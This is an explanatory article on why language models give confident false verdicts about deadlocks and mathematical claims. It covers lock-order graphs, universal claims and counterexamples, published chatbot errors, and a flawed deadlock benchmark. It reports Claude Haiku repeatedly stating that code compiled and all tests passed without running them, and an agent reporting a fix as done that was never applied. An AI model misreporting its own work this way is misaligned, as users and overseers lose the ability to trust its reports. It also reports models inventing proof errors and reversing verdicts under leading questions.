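# Confident wrong answers from language models on deadlocks, inequalities and proofs

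## Deadlocks, inequalities and claims about every case

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let people use one through a chat window. Programmers ask chatbots whether a piece of code can freeze, and students and mathematicians ask whether a formula holds for all positive numbers. Both questions have a yes-or-no answer, but saying that the code never freezes or that the formula always holds is a claim about a very large number of cases, often infinitely many. Chatbots have sometimes made such claims firmly when they were false. Understanding why this mistake is easy to make and hard to notice requires a little knowledge of how programs share resources, school algebra and elementary logic.

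### Threads, locks and the smallest deadlock

Most large programs do several things at once. A browser, for example, draws one image while it downloads the next. Programs do this with threads, which Lee (2006), in *The Problem with Threads*, defines as "sequential processes that share memory". Each thread carries out its steps in order, and all the threads read and change the same data. The operating system decides which thread runs at any moment and can switch between them after almost any step. An interleaving is one possible order of all the threads' steps. The programmer does not choose it, and it can differ between runs.

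If two threads each add a deposit to the same bank balance, both may read the old balance before either writes the new one, and one deposit is lost. A lock protects shared data from this error because only one thread can hold it at a time. A thread that requests a lock already in use waits until the holder releases it.

Using two locks creates a new problem. Suppose lock A protects one account, lock B protects another, and a transfer between them needs both locks. Thread 1 and thread 2 transfer money in opposite directions.

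| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take A | take B |
| 2 | take B | take A |
| 3 | release B | release A |
| 4 | release A | release B |

Here is the order of events that blocks both:

1. Thread 1 takes A.
2. The system switches to thread 2, which takes B.
3. Thread 2 requests A. Thread 1 holds A, so thread 2 waits.
4. Thread 1 resumes and requests B. Thread 2 holds B, so thread 1 waits.

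Neither thread can now reach the step where it would release a lock. This is a deadlock, in which each of several threads waits for a lock that another of them holds, so none can continue. *Common Concurrency Problems* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) uses the same two-lock program as its basic example and stresses that it does not always deadlock. If thread 1 finishes all four steps before thread 2 starts, no deadlock occurs. A programmer could run the code a hundred times without seeing one.

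Deadlocks occur regularly in mature software. Lu and colleagues studied 105 concurrency bugs in MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice, and 31 were deadlocks, according to the same textbook chapter. In programs of that size, the two requests rarely appear side by side as they do in the table, because each may be inside a function that hides the lock from the calling code.

### The four conditions and the lock-order graph

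Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, identified four conditions that must all hold before a deadlock can arise:

- **Mutual exclusion:** a thread has exclusive control of the lock it holds.
- **Hold and wait:** a thread keeps the locks it has while it waits for more.
- **No preemption:** nothing can take a lock away from a thread by force.
- **Circular wait:** there is a closed chain of threads, each holding a lock that the next one is requesting.

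Deadlock is impossible if any one of the four conditions is missing. Whether the four together guarantee a deadlock depends on whether they describe a program or a single moment during a run. Course notes from the University of Virginia call them necessary but not sufficient, because a program can make a circular wait possible and still finish safely on most runs. Coffman and colleagues were describing a single moment. If a closed chain of waiting threads exists at that moment, and there is only one of each lock, the threads in the chain are already stuck.

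Programmers look for possible circular waits with a lock-order graph, a diagram with an arrow from lock A to lock B whenever some thread requests B while holding A. In the bank example, thread 1 contributes the arrow A → B and thread 2 the arrow B → A, which form a loop. Williams, Thies and Ernst (2005) built a tool that looks for such loops in Java libraries. The Linux kernel has a checker that collects the arrows while the system runs. According to Molnar and van de Ven, in *Runtime locking correctness validator*, it can report a loop even if the deadlock has never happened, because it needs to observe each thread's locking sequence only once, at any time. It collects no arrows from code paths that have not yet run, so its guarantee covers only sequences that have occurred.

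A loop is a warning sign, but some loops are harmless. If both threads must first take a third lock and hold it throughout the transfer, only one can make the transfer at a time, so the loop can't cause a deadlock. In *Beyond Per-Thread Lock Sets*, Sulzmann (2025) shows that existing tools can miss these "guard locks".

The absence of a loop rules out deadlock, provided that threads wait for nothing except locks. The usual way to prevent loops is to number the locks and require every thread to take them in rising order. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' lecture notes *Common Concurrency Problems* (2026) explain why this works for every possible interleaving, without listing them. Suppose a thread is waiting for lock 3. The thread that holds lock 3 may be waiting too, but only for a lock with a higher number, and the holder of that lock can be waiting only for one higher still. The numbers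 cannot rise forever, so the chain ends at a thread that is waiting for nothing and can carry on.

### An inequality and its domain

An inequality states that one quantity is at least as large as another, and its domain is the set of values the statement covers. A standard example is that for all positive numbers a and b,

a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

For 2 and 8 the left side is 10 and the right side is 8. The proof takes one line:

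0 ≤ (√a − √b)² = a − 2√(ab) + b.

The square of a real number is never negative, and moving the middle term across gives the inequality. The square is zero only if √a = √b, so the two sides are equal exactly when a = b.

The domain is part of the claim because the inequality can fail outside it. When a = b = −1, the left side is −2 and the right side is 2. The proof also fails there, since −1 has no real square root.

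A small change to the formula shows how misleading examples can be. Replacing the 2 with 2.001 gives the claim that a + b ≥ 2.001√(ab) for all positive a and b. All 120 pairs of different whole numbers from 1 to 16 satisfy it, but it is false because at a = b = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is 2.001. Anyone who knew that the two sides of the original are equal when a = b would have known to check there, since any constant larger than 2 makes the inequality fail at those points. In harder inequalities, the place to check is rarely so obvious.

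### One counterexample, and no number of successes

"This code cannot deadlock" and "this inequality holds for all positive a and b" have the same logical form. Each is a universal claim, a statement that some property P holds for every case x in a set D:

for every x in D, P(x).

For the code, D is the set of interleavings and P is the property of not ending in deadlock. For the inequality, D is the set of pairs of positive numbers. A single member of D for which P fails is a counterexample and refutes the claim. Cases where P holds prove the claim only if they cover all of D.

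A claim that a program can deadlock is therefore much easier to check than a claim that it cannot. Anyone who thinks the bank program can deadlock can write down the four events above, and a reader can follow them in a minute. No single sequence of events can show that a program never deadlocks, so that claim needs an argument that covers every case, and the reader has to check the argument.

How many cases are there? For n threads of k steps each, Bindal, Bansal and Lal (2012), in *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, give the number of interleavings as

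(nk)! / (k!)ⁿ.

Two threads of four steps therefore have 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 orders. A third thread of the same length raises the count to 12!/(4!)³ = 34,650. Two threads of a hundred steps, still a tiny program, have about 10⁵⁹. These counts include many orders that the locks forbid. In the bank program, only four of the 70 can run to the end. In every other possible run, each thread takes its first lock, in either order, and then the program is stuck. An inequality over the real numbers has infinitely many cases, so they can't all be listed.

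Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered testing a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...", and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the program's internal structure. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains an exception: if the set of cases is finite and small enough to try in full, as seventy interleavings are, trying them all is a proof.

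A deadlock can go unnoticed for years despite careful review and testing, as it did in Lee's own project. Around 2000, Lee's group at Berkeley wrote the core of a modelling program called Ptolemy II. Reviewers, including concurrency experts, went through the code, and the tests executed every line. The code came into wide use, and the group observed no problem until it deadlocked on April 26, 2004. Tests can execute every line without covering every order in which the lines can run, and Lee suggests that only a tiny share of the possible orders ever occurs on ordinary machines.

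Finding a bug can be easier than you'd expect from these numbers. Bindal and colleagues cite experiments by Musuvathi and Qadeer on real applications, in which every known bug appeared in some run with at most two forced switches between threads. The bank deadlock needs only one. It therefore makes sense to try the schedules with the fewest forced switches first, though finding no bug in them doesn't prove that the other schedules have none.

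### Verdicts, final answers and proofs

A reply about code or mathematics can be right in its verdict, final answer or proof and wrong in another of these. The verdict is a yes or no, such as whether the code can deadlock or whether an inequality holds. The final answer is a specific value or expression, such as the largest constant c for which a + b ≥ c√(ab) for all positive a and b. A proof is sound if every step follows.

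Someone can find the right constant without proving it. Trying a = b = 1 shows that c cannot exceed 2, and someone who then guesses that the answer is 2 is correct. The other half of the proof is to show that 2 works for every other pair, and the test at a = b = 1 does not help with that. A grader who looks only at the final answer will still give full marks.

Verdicts are even weaker evidence, since random guessing gets half of them right when yes and no are equally common. A model might reply, "this code cannot deadlock, because every thread releases the locks it takes". That verdict is correct for some programs, but the reason given does not prove it for any of them, because the text of the bank program also has a release for every lock and that program deadlocks. Applying the stated reason to a program known to fail is a quick way to expose a bad argument, though an argument that passes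 this test may still be unsound. Because a correct verdict can come with a bad argument, studies that score verdicts or final answers measure something different from studies in which graders read the proofs.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on text. It writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every possible choice, given all the text so far, and the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text. This procedure can produce a correct analysis, because training on enormous numbers of programs and proofs enables the network to do substantial computation as it generates the reply. But the procedure doesn't run the user's code or step through the interleavings one by one, and the model can write "this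 code cannot deadlock" without first doing any analysis.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write extended working before it replies, largely through rewards for correct results on problems with checkable answers. In that working it can draw up the lock-order graph, try a = b, notice that something fails and start again. This gives it many more chances to find a counterexample. But the working is still generated text, and a false step in it can carry over into the reply. If the reward depends only on the final answer, flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

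When the model can use tools, it can write a program, have separate software run it, and work from the output. That output comes from running the code rather than predicting what it would do. For two threads of four steps each, a short program can try all 70 orders and settle whether a deadlock is possible. For larger programs, or for inequalities over the real numbers, running examples only samples the cases, and a universal claim still needs an argument or a tool built to check such claims. If the model simplifies the user's code before testing it and leaves out a lock, the result may be correct for the simplified code but may not hold for the original.

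## The recorded cases and what they can show

Published cases of false assurances about code and mathematics range from a short forum post to a study of 27 working sessions. They differ most in how much a reader can check. Some include the code or formula needed to confirm the error, while others give only one person's account.

### False assurances about locks

The plainest example of a false "no deadlock" verdict is *Gemini 2.5 can lie so confidently*, an undated post on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor. Google's Gemini 2.5 had proposed some changes, and the user, who already doubted them, asked whether it was sure they wouldn't introduce deadlocks. Gemini said it was, and gave the same answer when the user told it to investigate deeply. The user applied the changes and hit a deadlock. OpenAI's o4-mini then fixed the problem. Both models were new in spring 2025, so the post probably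 dates from that year.

The user published no code and only a joking paraphrase of Gemini's replies. Nobody else can tell whether the locks formed a loop, whether the program had deadlocked or stalled for some other reason, or whether Gemini had run anything before it answered. The comparison with o4-mini is also unfair, because Gemini had to predict a deadlock, while the user consulted o4-mini after the program had frozen.

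Garosi published far more in *My argument with Claude* (May 2026): the prompts, two versions of the code and the compiler's errors. Garosi maintains a program called whenever, which can run several scripts at once. An earlier design used lock files and had left scripts hanging in deadlocks. The replacement was to be a set of "named mutexes" (a mutex is a lock). One function would take the lock with a given name, and another would release it later. Garosi asked Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model that GitHub offered free, to write both functions in Rust.

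When Rust code takes a lock, it receives a value called a guard, and the lock stays taken only while the guard exists. Rust destroys the guard automatically when the block of code that owns it ends. A function that is meant to return with the lock still taken therefore has to store the guard somewhere that outlives the function. Claude's first version has a comment that promises this, "Store the guard to keep the lock alive", above the line

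```
store_guard(name.to_string(), mutex_arc);
```

Despite the name `store_guard`, the value it stores is `mutex_arc`, a shared pointer to the lock. The guard stays behind in a temporary value and is gone by the time the function returns. In the second version, the branch that waits without a time limit reads

```
let _guard = mutex_to_lock.lock();
true
```

The guard's scope ends right after `true`, so Rust releases the lock before the caller receives the result. The branch with a time limit has the same fault. A comment further down even describes it: the release function "does not actually unlock the mutex (since we don't store the guard)".

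With either design, two scripts could ask for the same lock, both receive `true`, and both change the shared data at once, which is how the bank in the earlier example lost a deposit. The second version could not deadlock through its named locks, because no thread holds one while waiting for another. A verdict of "no deadlock" would therefore have been correct, even though the code was useless for protecting the data.

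Neither version compiled. The first called a method that Rust's standard lock does not have, and the second used a component that does not exist in the library Garosi had told Claude to use. In later prompts, Garosi asked Claude to double-check, then triple-check, then actually run the tests before calling them successful. Claude kept giving replies like "The code compiles successfully and all tests pass!" until Garosi complained that it had not done what it was asked and told it again to compile the code and run the tests. It then replied that it could not execute Rust code and could work only with GitHub repositories. Garosi gave up after about four hours and wrote the module by hand. The published complaint is about the compiler errors and does not mention the missing guard, so fixing only those errors might have put a lock that did not work into use.

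*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) is the fullest record of a language model working on real deadlocks. Pinto directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task), on eight database incidents over ten days at a large technology company. Five of the incidents depended on concurrency, and all five began with a wrong diagnosis or fix. In one, the agent wrote code to retry a job after a deadlock. Between attempts, the code called `rollback`, which cancels a database transaction's unsaved changes. The agent described this as safe in a comment, writing that "rollback discards only the orchestration state". But it also discarded earlier work that the program had not yet saved, and the mistake came to light when the next attempt to read the data failed. The lasting fix was to retry inside a savepoint, a marker that lets the database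 undo only what came after it.

This agent could run code and tests on a developer's machine, but the failures appeared only under the load of the live system. It could not query the live database itself, and the logging software had cut off the database's report of the deadlock. The agent could see that one process was waiting for a lock but not which process held it.

The agent made some of its corrections without anyone challenging it. In another incident, it noticed partway through that a line of the code contradicted its first guess. A few days earlier, it had reported a fix as done when the fix had never reached the code, and it corrected the report in a later turn.

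The transcripts in Pinto's study contain company data, so Pinto cannot release them, and Pinto alone directed the agent and classified its errors. About 79% of the model calls went to an open-weights model from DeepSeek and about 17% to Claude Opus. Pinto did not trace individual mistakes to either model, so a mistake recorded as Claude Code's may well have come from DeepSeek's model.

Johal's *War Story* describes an outage in March 2026 that began when a team accepted a suggestion from Claude Code. The suggestion moved part of a function called `Allow` into a helper, and in the printed code both take the same lock. In the language Go, a thread cannot take a lock it already holds, so `Allow` would wait forever on its very first call. But Johal reports that the unit tests passed and that a tenth of the live traffic ran normally for eight minutes, and neither fits the printed code. The article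 also gives two different response times for the old version, 120 milliseconds and 2.4 seconds. This kind of bug does occur, but these inconsistencies make the story poor evidence that a model caused an outage with it.

None of these accounts includes a false "no deadlock" verdict along with the code and the full conversation, so the public record on deadlock verdicts is limited.

### An inequality, a lattice and a digit puzzle

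Mathematical cases are easier to check, because the formula is often all that a reader needs. The closest match to the inequalities described earlier is in *ChatGPT5.2-Pro proved something for me* (2026), a mathematician's blog post from January. The mathematician wanted a proof that

f(t) = t⁸ (e⁻ᵗ + 2⁸e⁻²ᵗ + 3⁸e⁻³ᵗ + …)

decreases for all positive t. ChatGPT replied with a proof that the function still decreases with t⁹ in place of t⁸. This was a sensible plan, since dividing a positive decreasing function by t leaves it decreasing, so the t⁹ claim would imply the t⁸ one. But the t⁹ claim is false. The function's value is about 40,320 at t = 1 and about 41,860 at t = 6, and a function that has risen between two points is not decreasing. Two evaluations on a calculator are enough to show that the proof contains an error somewhere, without reading a line of it.

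When the mathematician pointed this out, ChatGPT wrote a second proof, which had a sign error. When asked the original question, Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced the same false proof that ChatGPT had given first.

About two months later the mathematician tried again, first using Sage, a mathematics program, to differentiate the formula. This left a long expression to prove positive. ChatGPT worked for 75 minutes and suggested expanding the expression in powers of t. If every coefficient is positive, so is the sum for every positive t. There are infinitely many coefficients, but the fastest-growing terms, t·e⁸ᵗ − 8e⁸ᵗ, contribute 8ⁿ⁻¹(n − 64)/n! to the coefficient of tⁿ. That is positive once n exceeds 64, and by then the other terms contribute positive amounts too. Only the first 64 coefficients need individual checks, and the mathematician confirmed the calculation in Sage. The original claim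 was true, so a grader who scored only the verdict would have given the first and last attempts the same score.

A false verdict appears in *Ask What ChatGPT Can do for Math. III* (2026), which the Canadian Mathematical Society published in its Notes in March. The question concerned lattices. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements x and y have a join x ∨ y, the smallest element above both, and a meet x ∧ y, the largest element below both. An element other than the lowest is join-irreducible if it is not the join of two smaller elements. The prompt asked about finite modular lattices, which satisfy a weak form of the distributive law:

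if a is join-irreducible and a ≤ b ∨ c, must a ≤ b or a ≤ c?

ChatGPT answered yes, but the five-element lattice M₃ is a counterexample. It has a bottom, a top, and three elements a, b and c between them, none of which is above another. The join b ∨ c is the top, so a lies below it, but a lies below neither b nor c. The same happens with three different lines through one point of a plane. Any two of them span the plane, so the third lies in their span but in neither line.

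ChatGPT's argument was that if a were below neither b nor c, it would split into a join of smaller elements. In a distributive lattice that is right, because

a = a ∧ (b ∨ c) = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c).

The second equality can fail in a modular lattice. In M₃, both meets on the right are the bottom element, so their join is also the bottom element rather than a. The argument is presented as a proof about modular lattices, but it proves the statement only for distributive ones.

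The same article records a bad proof by ChatGPT of a correct theorem, that a finite lattice is distributive if all its join-irreducible elements have the property in the question above. ChatGPT wrote x as a join of join-irreducible elements and then, according to the article's analysis, distributed the meet over them, which assumes the conclusion. For a correct proof, let p be any join-irreducible element below x ∧ (y ∨ z). Then p is below x, and it is below y or below z, so it is below x ∧ y or x ∧ z. Every element of a finite lattice is the join of the join-irreducibles below it, so x ∧ (y ∨ z) ≤ (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z). The reverse inequality holds in every lattice. ChatGPT also gave the pentagon lattice N₅ as an example of a modular lattice, but N₅ is the standard example of a non-modular one. The article does not identify the version of ChatGPT, and it prints no follow-up turns, so it provides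 no evidence about retractions.

Other mathematicians have reported proofs that rely on an assumption the user had not made. In *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), an AI system derived an error bound for a function whose second derivative keeps the same sign, but the derivation treated the second derivative as constant. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes a false lemma about the Collatz problem. The model had proved the lemma for one kind of sequence and assumed, without saying so, that there was no other kind. When the project's models were asked to verify the lemma, they checked the algebra, which was correct for the sequences it covered. Someone reading such a proof line by line can miss the fault because the proof never mentions the missing case. A better test is to ask where the proof uses each assumption and whether the user had made that assumption.

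Omitted cases are also what went wrong in a puzzle that Gasarch (2026), in *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong*, had already solved by hand. It asks for all digits A to E, with A not zero and repeats allowed, such that

ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320.

Gasarch found seven solutions and asked ChatGPT for a complete list to see whether any were missing. ChatGPT's list was the shorter one. "These are all the solutions" is a universal claim about every other combination of digits, and in this puzzle a reader can check it in a few lines. Adding up the columns and dividing by 5 gives

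2000A + 400B + 60C + 8D + E = 4064.

The last three terms come to at most 621, which leaves few choices for A and B:

| A, B | Left for 60C + 8D + E | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 64 | 20080, 20078, 20104 |
| 1, 5 | 64 | 15080, 15078, 15104 |
| 1, 4 | 464 | 14754 |

Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow gave the puzzle to a paid version of ChatGPT, which wrote a program to try every combination and found all seven. There are only 90,000 five-digit numbers to test, and a search that tests them all is a proof. Fortnow also asked it to solve the puzzle by logic, and it did.

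### A reversed verdict and an invented error

In two further cases, the answers changed with how the user phrased the question. One is a July 2026 conversation with a paid version of ChatGPT, which Ostroff, writing as JSO, printed in full in *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (2026). They discussed this argument: either there is nothing or there is something; it is not the case that there is nothing; therefore there is something. The argument is sound, which in logic means that its conclusion follows from its premises and its premises are true.

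ChatGPT first called the argument sound. Ostroff asked whether it was sure that both premises were true, and it answered no. When he asked for a yes or no on soundness, it again answered no, on the ground that nobody had independently shown the second premise to be true. Ostroff then asked whether that premise was false, and ChatGPT again called the argument sound, although he had supplied no new facts in between. It was wrong to deny soundness on that ground, because soundness depends on whether the premises are true, not on whether anyone has proved them.

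ChatGPT eventually agreed that it had made "three distinct logical mistakes", but the other two are much less clear. One was a remark that "there is nothing" can mean "there is nothing here", which was unnecessary but did no harm. The other was writing "something exists" as

∃x(x = x),

The formula ∃x(x = x) reads "there is an x that is equal to itself". Ostroff objected that this is a law of identity, and ChatGPT replied "Correct." But the law of identity is that every x equals itself, while this formula is a standard way to write that something exists. Since everything equals itself, the formula is true exactly when there is at least one thing. Ostroff's written analysis is right that most systems of logic assume there is at least one object, and that in those systems the formula is automatically true and gives no information about the world. For systems without that assumption, ChatGPT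 proposed ∃x⊤ as a replacement, which is true in exactly the same situations as the formula it withdrew. The transcript therefore records at least one retraction of a defensible claim. The section on retractions considers why models do this.

In 2026, the set theorist Karagila tested how ChatGPT would respond to a false premise, as described in *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*. Karagila asked the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 where the mistake was in the "incorrect proof" of a result from a peer-reviewed paper that Karagila had co-written. ChatGPT first blamed a step that is not in the paper. When Karagila objected, it agreed, but then claimed that the paper misapplied a known theorem. It defended this second objection against everything Karagila cited until the free allowance ran out.

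On another day, in a fresh chat, Karagila asked ChatGPT to analyze the proof without suggesting that anything was wrong, and it replied that the proof seemed to hold up. This fits the idea that the word "incorrect" produced the invented errors, but Karagila ran each prompt only once. Gemini 3 judged the proof probably correct in its "thinking" mode, but in its "Pro" mode it reported a mistake in Lemma 3.2, and the paper has no Lemma 3.2. A claimed error in a proof should be easy to check, because the critic can point to the line. A set theorist could see that the lines cited here were missing or harmless, but a student might not have.

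### How far the cases reach

The conditions of the cases vary a good deal, and several authors left some of them out.

| Case | Date | Model | What led to a correction | Could it run code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini 2.5 can lie so confidently* | probably 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | the program froze | not reported |
| Garosi | May 2026 | Claude Haiku | a demand to run the tests | no |
| Pinto, retry after deadlock | 2026 | DeepSeek or Claude Opus | a new failure | yes, but not on the live system |
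| *ChatGPT5.2-Pro proved something for me* | by January 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 3 Pro | the user noticed a false claim | not reported |
| *Ask What ChatGPT Can do for Math. III* | by March 2026 | ChatGPT, version unknown | none printed | not reported |
| Gasarch | about November 2025 | free ChatGPT | a solution by hand | not reported; the paid version could |
| Ostroff | July 2026 | paid ChatGPT, version unknown | repeated questions | no sign of it |
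| Karagila | 2026 | free ChatGPT 5.2 | none in that chat | not reported |

One verified case is enough to refute the claim that chatbots never make a certain mistake. The lattice, the t⁹ function and the digit puzzle count as verified cases, provided that the replies were reported accurately, but the Cursor post does not.

However many of these cases are collected, they can't give a failure rate, because they don't show how many people asked. If a million people ask about locks and one in 10,000 gets a false assurance, that makes 100 possible blog posts, the same number as if a thousand people ask and one in ten gets a false assurance. People seldom write up a chatbot's correct answers about locks, and some collections leave out correct answers by design. The Canadian article, the third in a series, gathers examples in which ChatGPT misleads, after two parts about how useful it can be. The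 January post on the inequality is less selective, since its author wrote it to describe a success and mentioned the failed attempts along the way, but nobody knows how many similar requests went well at the first try. To measure a failure rate, researchers have to choose the questions in advance and count the successes too.

A case is hard to reproduce even with the exact prompt. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) notes that the same prompt often produces different code on a second run, and that updates to a model change its behaviour. Ostroff complained in *LLMs*, an essay of September 2025, that an example that fails in one run or on one model may work on the next. Results also depend on the software around the model. In April 2026, after two months of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in that software and none in the models.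 One of them, described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning during a session, which made it seem forgetful.

It is sometimes uncertain which model gave the answer. Gasarch published in February 2026, but a comment from Fortnow dates the conversation to about November, and Gasarch guessed that the model was GPT-5.1. One reader reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved the puzzle, and another thought the linked conversation looked like Gemini's. The dates in the inequality post also leave some doubt about the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so an older version may have written the bad proof two months before the second attempt.

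Many of these errors will not recur with current models, but newer models have made others in much harder mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a mathematician named Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof that two important constructions in algebra coincide. An automated reviewer called OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it. Older cases, such as the one about a lattice with five elements, should therefore not be read as a description of what models get wrong now.

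Reports of errors can be wrong too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed what people had established about ten results that OpenAI announced in August. One apparent error, a reversed sign or condition, arose because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol. The reviewers withdrew the objection once they saw the typeset source.

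## Judging whether locks can deadlock

Two small programs, neither taken from a published test of chatbots, show how a "no deadlock" verdict can be wrong. Both are cases where it isn't enough to use the common shortcut of looking for two threads that take the same two locks in opposite orders.

### Three threads in a ring

| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Thread 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take A | take B | take C |
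| 2 | take B | take C | take A |
| 3 | release both | release both | release both |

These threads can deadlock if each takes its first lock before any takes its second. Thread 1 then holds A and waits for B, thread 2 holds B and waits for C, and thread 3 holds C and waits for A. Comparing the threads two at a time misses this, because each pair of locks is used by only one thread, so no two threads take the same pair in opposite orders. The lock-order graph has the loop A → B → C → A, which appears only when all three arrows are drawn. If thread 3 took A before C, all three threads would take their locks in alphabetical order and could not deadlock.

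How likely is the deadlock? Suppose that a scheduler repeatedly picks one of the threads able to move, each with equal probability, and that each move takes one lock. The threads are in equivalent positions at the start, so let thread 1 go first and take A. All three can still move, and each has a 1/3 chance of going next:

- If thread 1 goes again, it takes B. It now has everything it needs and will finish, and the other two threads cannot form a loop without it.
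- If thread 2 goes, it takes B, and thread 1 has to wait. The next pick is between thread 2, which would take C and escape, and thread 3, which would take C and complete the deadlock.
- If thread 3 goes, it takes C and then has to wait for A. The next pick is between thread 1, which would take B and escape, and thread 2, which would take B and complete the deadlock.

The chance of deadlock is therefore

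1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

With this scheduler, the chance of missing the deadlock in ten runs is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. Ordinary tests miss it far more often, because an operating system does not pick a new thread at random after every step. Starting a thread usually takes longer than taking two free locks, so in a short test thread 1 has often finished before thread 2 begins.

In a program that runs for days, all three threads have to be between their first and second locks at the same moment. Suppose each thread goes through its steps a thousand times a second, at random times, and spends 100 nanoseconds between the two locks. The three intervals then overlap about

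3 × 1000³ × (10⁻⁷)² = 0.00003

times a second, or once in nine hours. For the two threads of the bank program the figure is 2 × 1000² × 10⁻⁷ = 0.2 times a second, or once every five seconds. (Threads also hold locks while they wait for each other, which makes the ring deadlock somewhat more frequent than this.) A test that catches the bank deadlock within a minute could easily miss the ring.

### A guard lock released too early

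The next program has two versions. In both, two threads do take locks A and B in opposite orders, but each thread takes a third lock, G, first. The versions differ only in when the threads release G.

| Step | Version 1, thread 1 | Version 1, thread 2 | Version 2, thread 1 | Version 2, thread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take G | take G | take G | take G |
| 2 | take A | take B | take A | take B |
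| 3 | take B | take A | release G | release G |
| 4 | release all | release all | take B | take A |
| 5 | | | release both | release both |

Version 1 cannot deadlock, because each thread holds the guard lock throughout. Someone who has learned the bank example will see the threads take the other locks in opposite orders and wrongly report a deadlock.

Version 2 can deadlock. Thread 1 takes G and A, then releases G. Thread 2 takes G and B, then releases G. Thread 1 then requests B, thread 2 requests A, and both are stuck. Someone who has learned that a guard lock makes opposite orders harmless will see G at the top of both functions and approve the code.

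Both versions produce the same lock-order graph, with the arrows G → A, G → B, A → B and B → A, so the graph alone can't show which version can deadlock. A reader also has to note which other locks the thread held when it made each request. In version 1, each thread holds G when it requests its second lock, so the two requests can't be waiting at the same time. In version 2, neither thread holds G at that point, so both can wait at once. Moving the release of G one line later, after the thread has both A and B, would make the program safe again.

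With the random scheduler, version 2 deadlocks a quarter of the time, compared with half the time without a guard. After thread 1 releases G, the scheduler has to pick thread 2 twice in a row, with even odds each time, so that it takes G and then B before thread 1 takes B. The misplaced guard makes the deadlock rarer, and therefore harder to find by testing, but doesn't prevent it.

Guard locks can be hard to recognize, since a lock held by one thread may protect work that other threads do. Sulzmann built a detector that accounts for such cases and ran it on recorded executions of standard benchmark programs. In four of the programs it found locks that a simpler method had missed, but both methods reported the same deadlocks. Guards of this kind may be uncommon, at least in those programs.

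A fair test of whether a model can judge locks needs programs like version 1, which cannot deadlock, as well as programs like version 2, which can. Otherwise, a model could get every program right by always giving the same answer.

### A deadlock test without deadlocks

In *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs*, Jain and Purandare (2025) asked five models, "Can you identify a potential deadlock in the following program?" They used 34 programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools, and 25 litmus tests, which are tiny programs that expose how a processor orders its memory operations. They read each reply and marked it yes or no. They concluded that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 effectively identify data races and deadlocks.

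None of the 59 programs can deadlock, so every model found zero deadlocks and missed zero. The accuracy figures therefore measure only false alarms.

| Model | False deadlock reports in 25 litmus tests | False deadlock reports in 34 SV-COMP programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25 | 32 |

A program that always printed "no deadlock" would have scored 100%, so the high scores don't measure how often a model would miss a real deadlock. The models' errors were reports of deadlocks that don't exist, the opposite of Gemini's false assurance in the Cursor post. The prompt's wording may have encouraged these errors, because asking a model to identify a potential deadlock suggests that there is one, much as Karagila's prompt suggested a mistake in the proof.

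The results on data races are more informative, because eight of the 34 SV-COMP programs contain one. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing controls the order, as with the lost bank deposit. GPT-4o reported a race in all 34 programs, so it found all eight races and raised 26 false alarms. GPT-4 found seven races and raised seven false alarms.

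All five models came out between 2022 and 2024. *Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs*, a newer version of the study that Jain and Purandare presented in March 2026, adds GPT-5, OpenAI's o1 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 was the best at finding concurrency bugs, followed by o1. The new version takes its programs from the same two collections, so its favourable result on deadlocks has the same weakness unless the selected programs include some that deadlock.

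### Writes that arrive out of order

That favourable result also depends on sequential consistency, which every example so far has assumed. It means that the threads' steps take effect one at a time, in a single order that keeps each thread's own steps in sequence. Real processors relax this for speed by letting a core queue its writes and carry on before they reach shared memory.

A relaxed memory model is a set of rules for how a thread's reads and writes can be reordered. Jain and Purandare tested language models on two of them. Under total store order, a thread can read from one location before its own earlier write to another has reached shared memory, but its writes arrive in order. Under partial store order, writes to different locations can also arrive out of order.

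One of the litmus tests shows the difference:

| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 2 | y = 3 |
| 2 | y = 1 | x = 4 |

Can the program end with x = 2 and y = 3? Under sequential consistency it cannot. For x to end as 2, the write x = 4 must come before x = 2. For y to end as 3, the write y = 1 must come before y = 3. Adding each thread's own order gives

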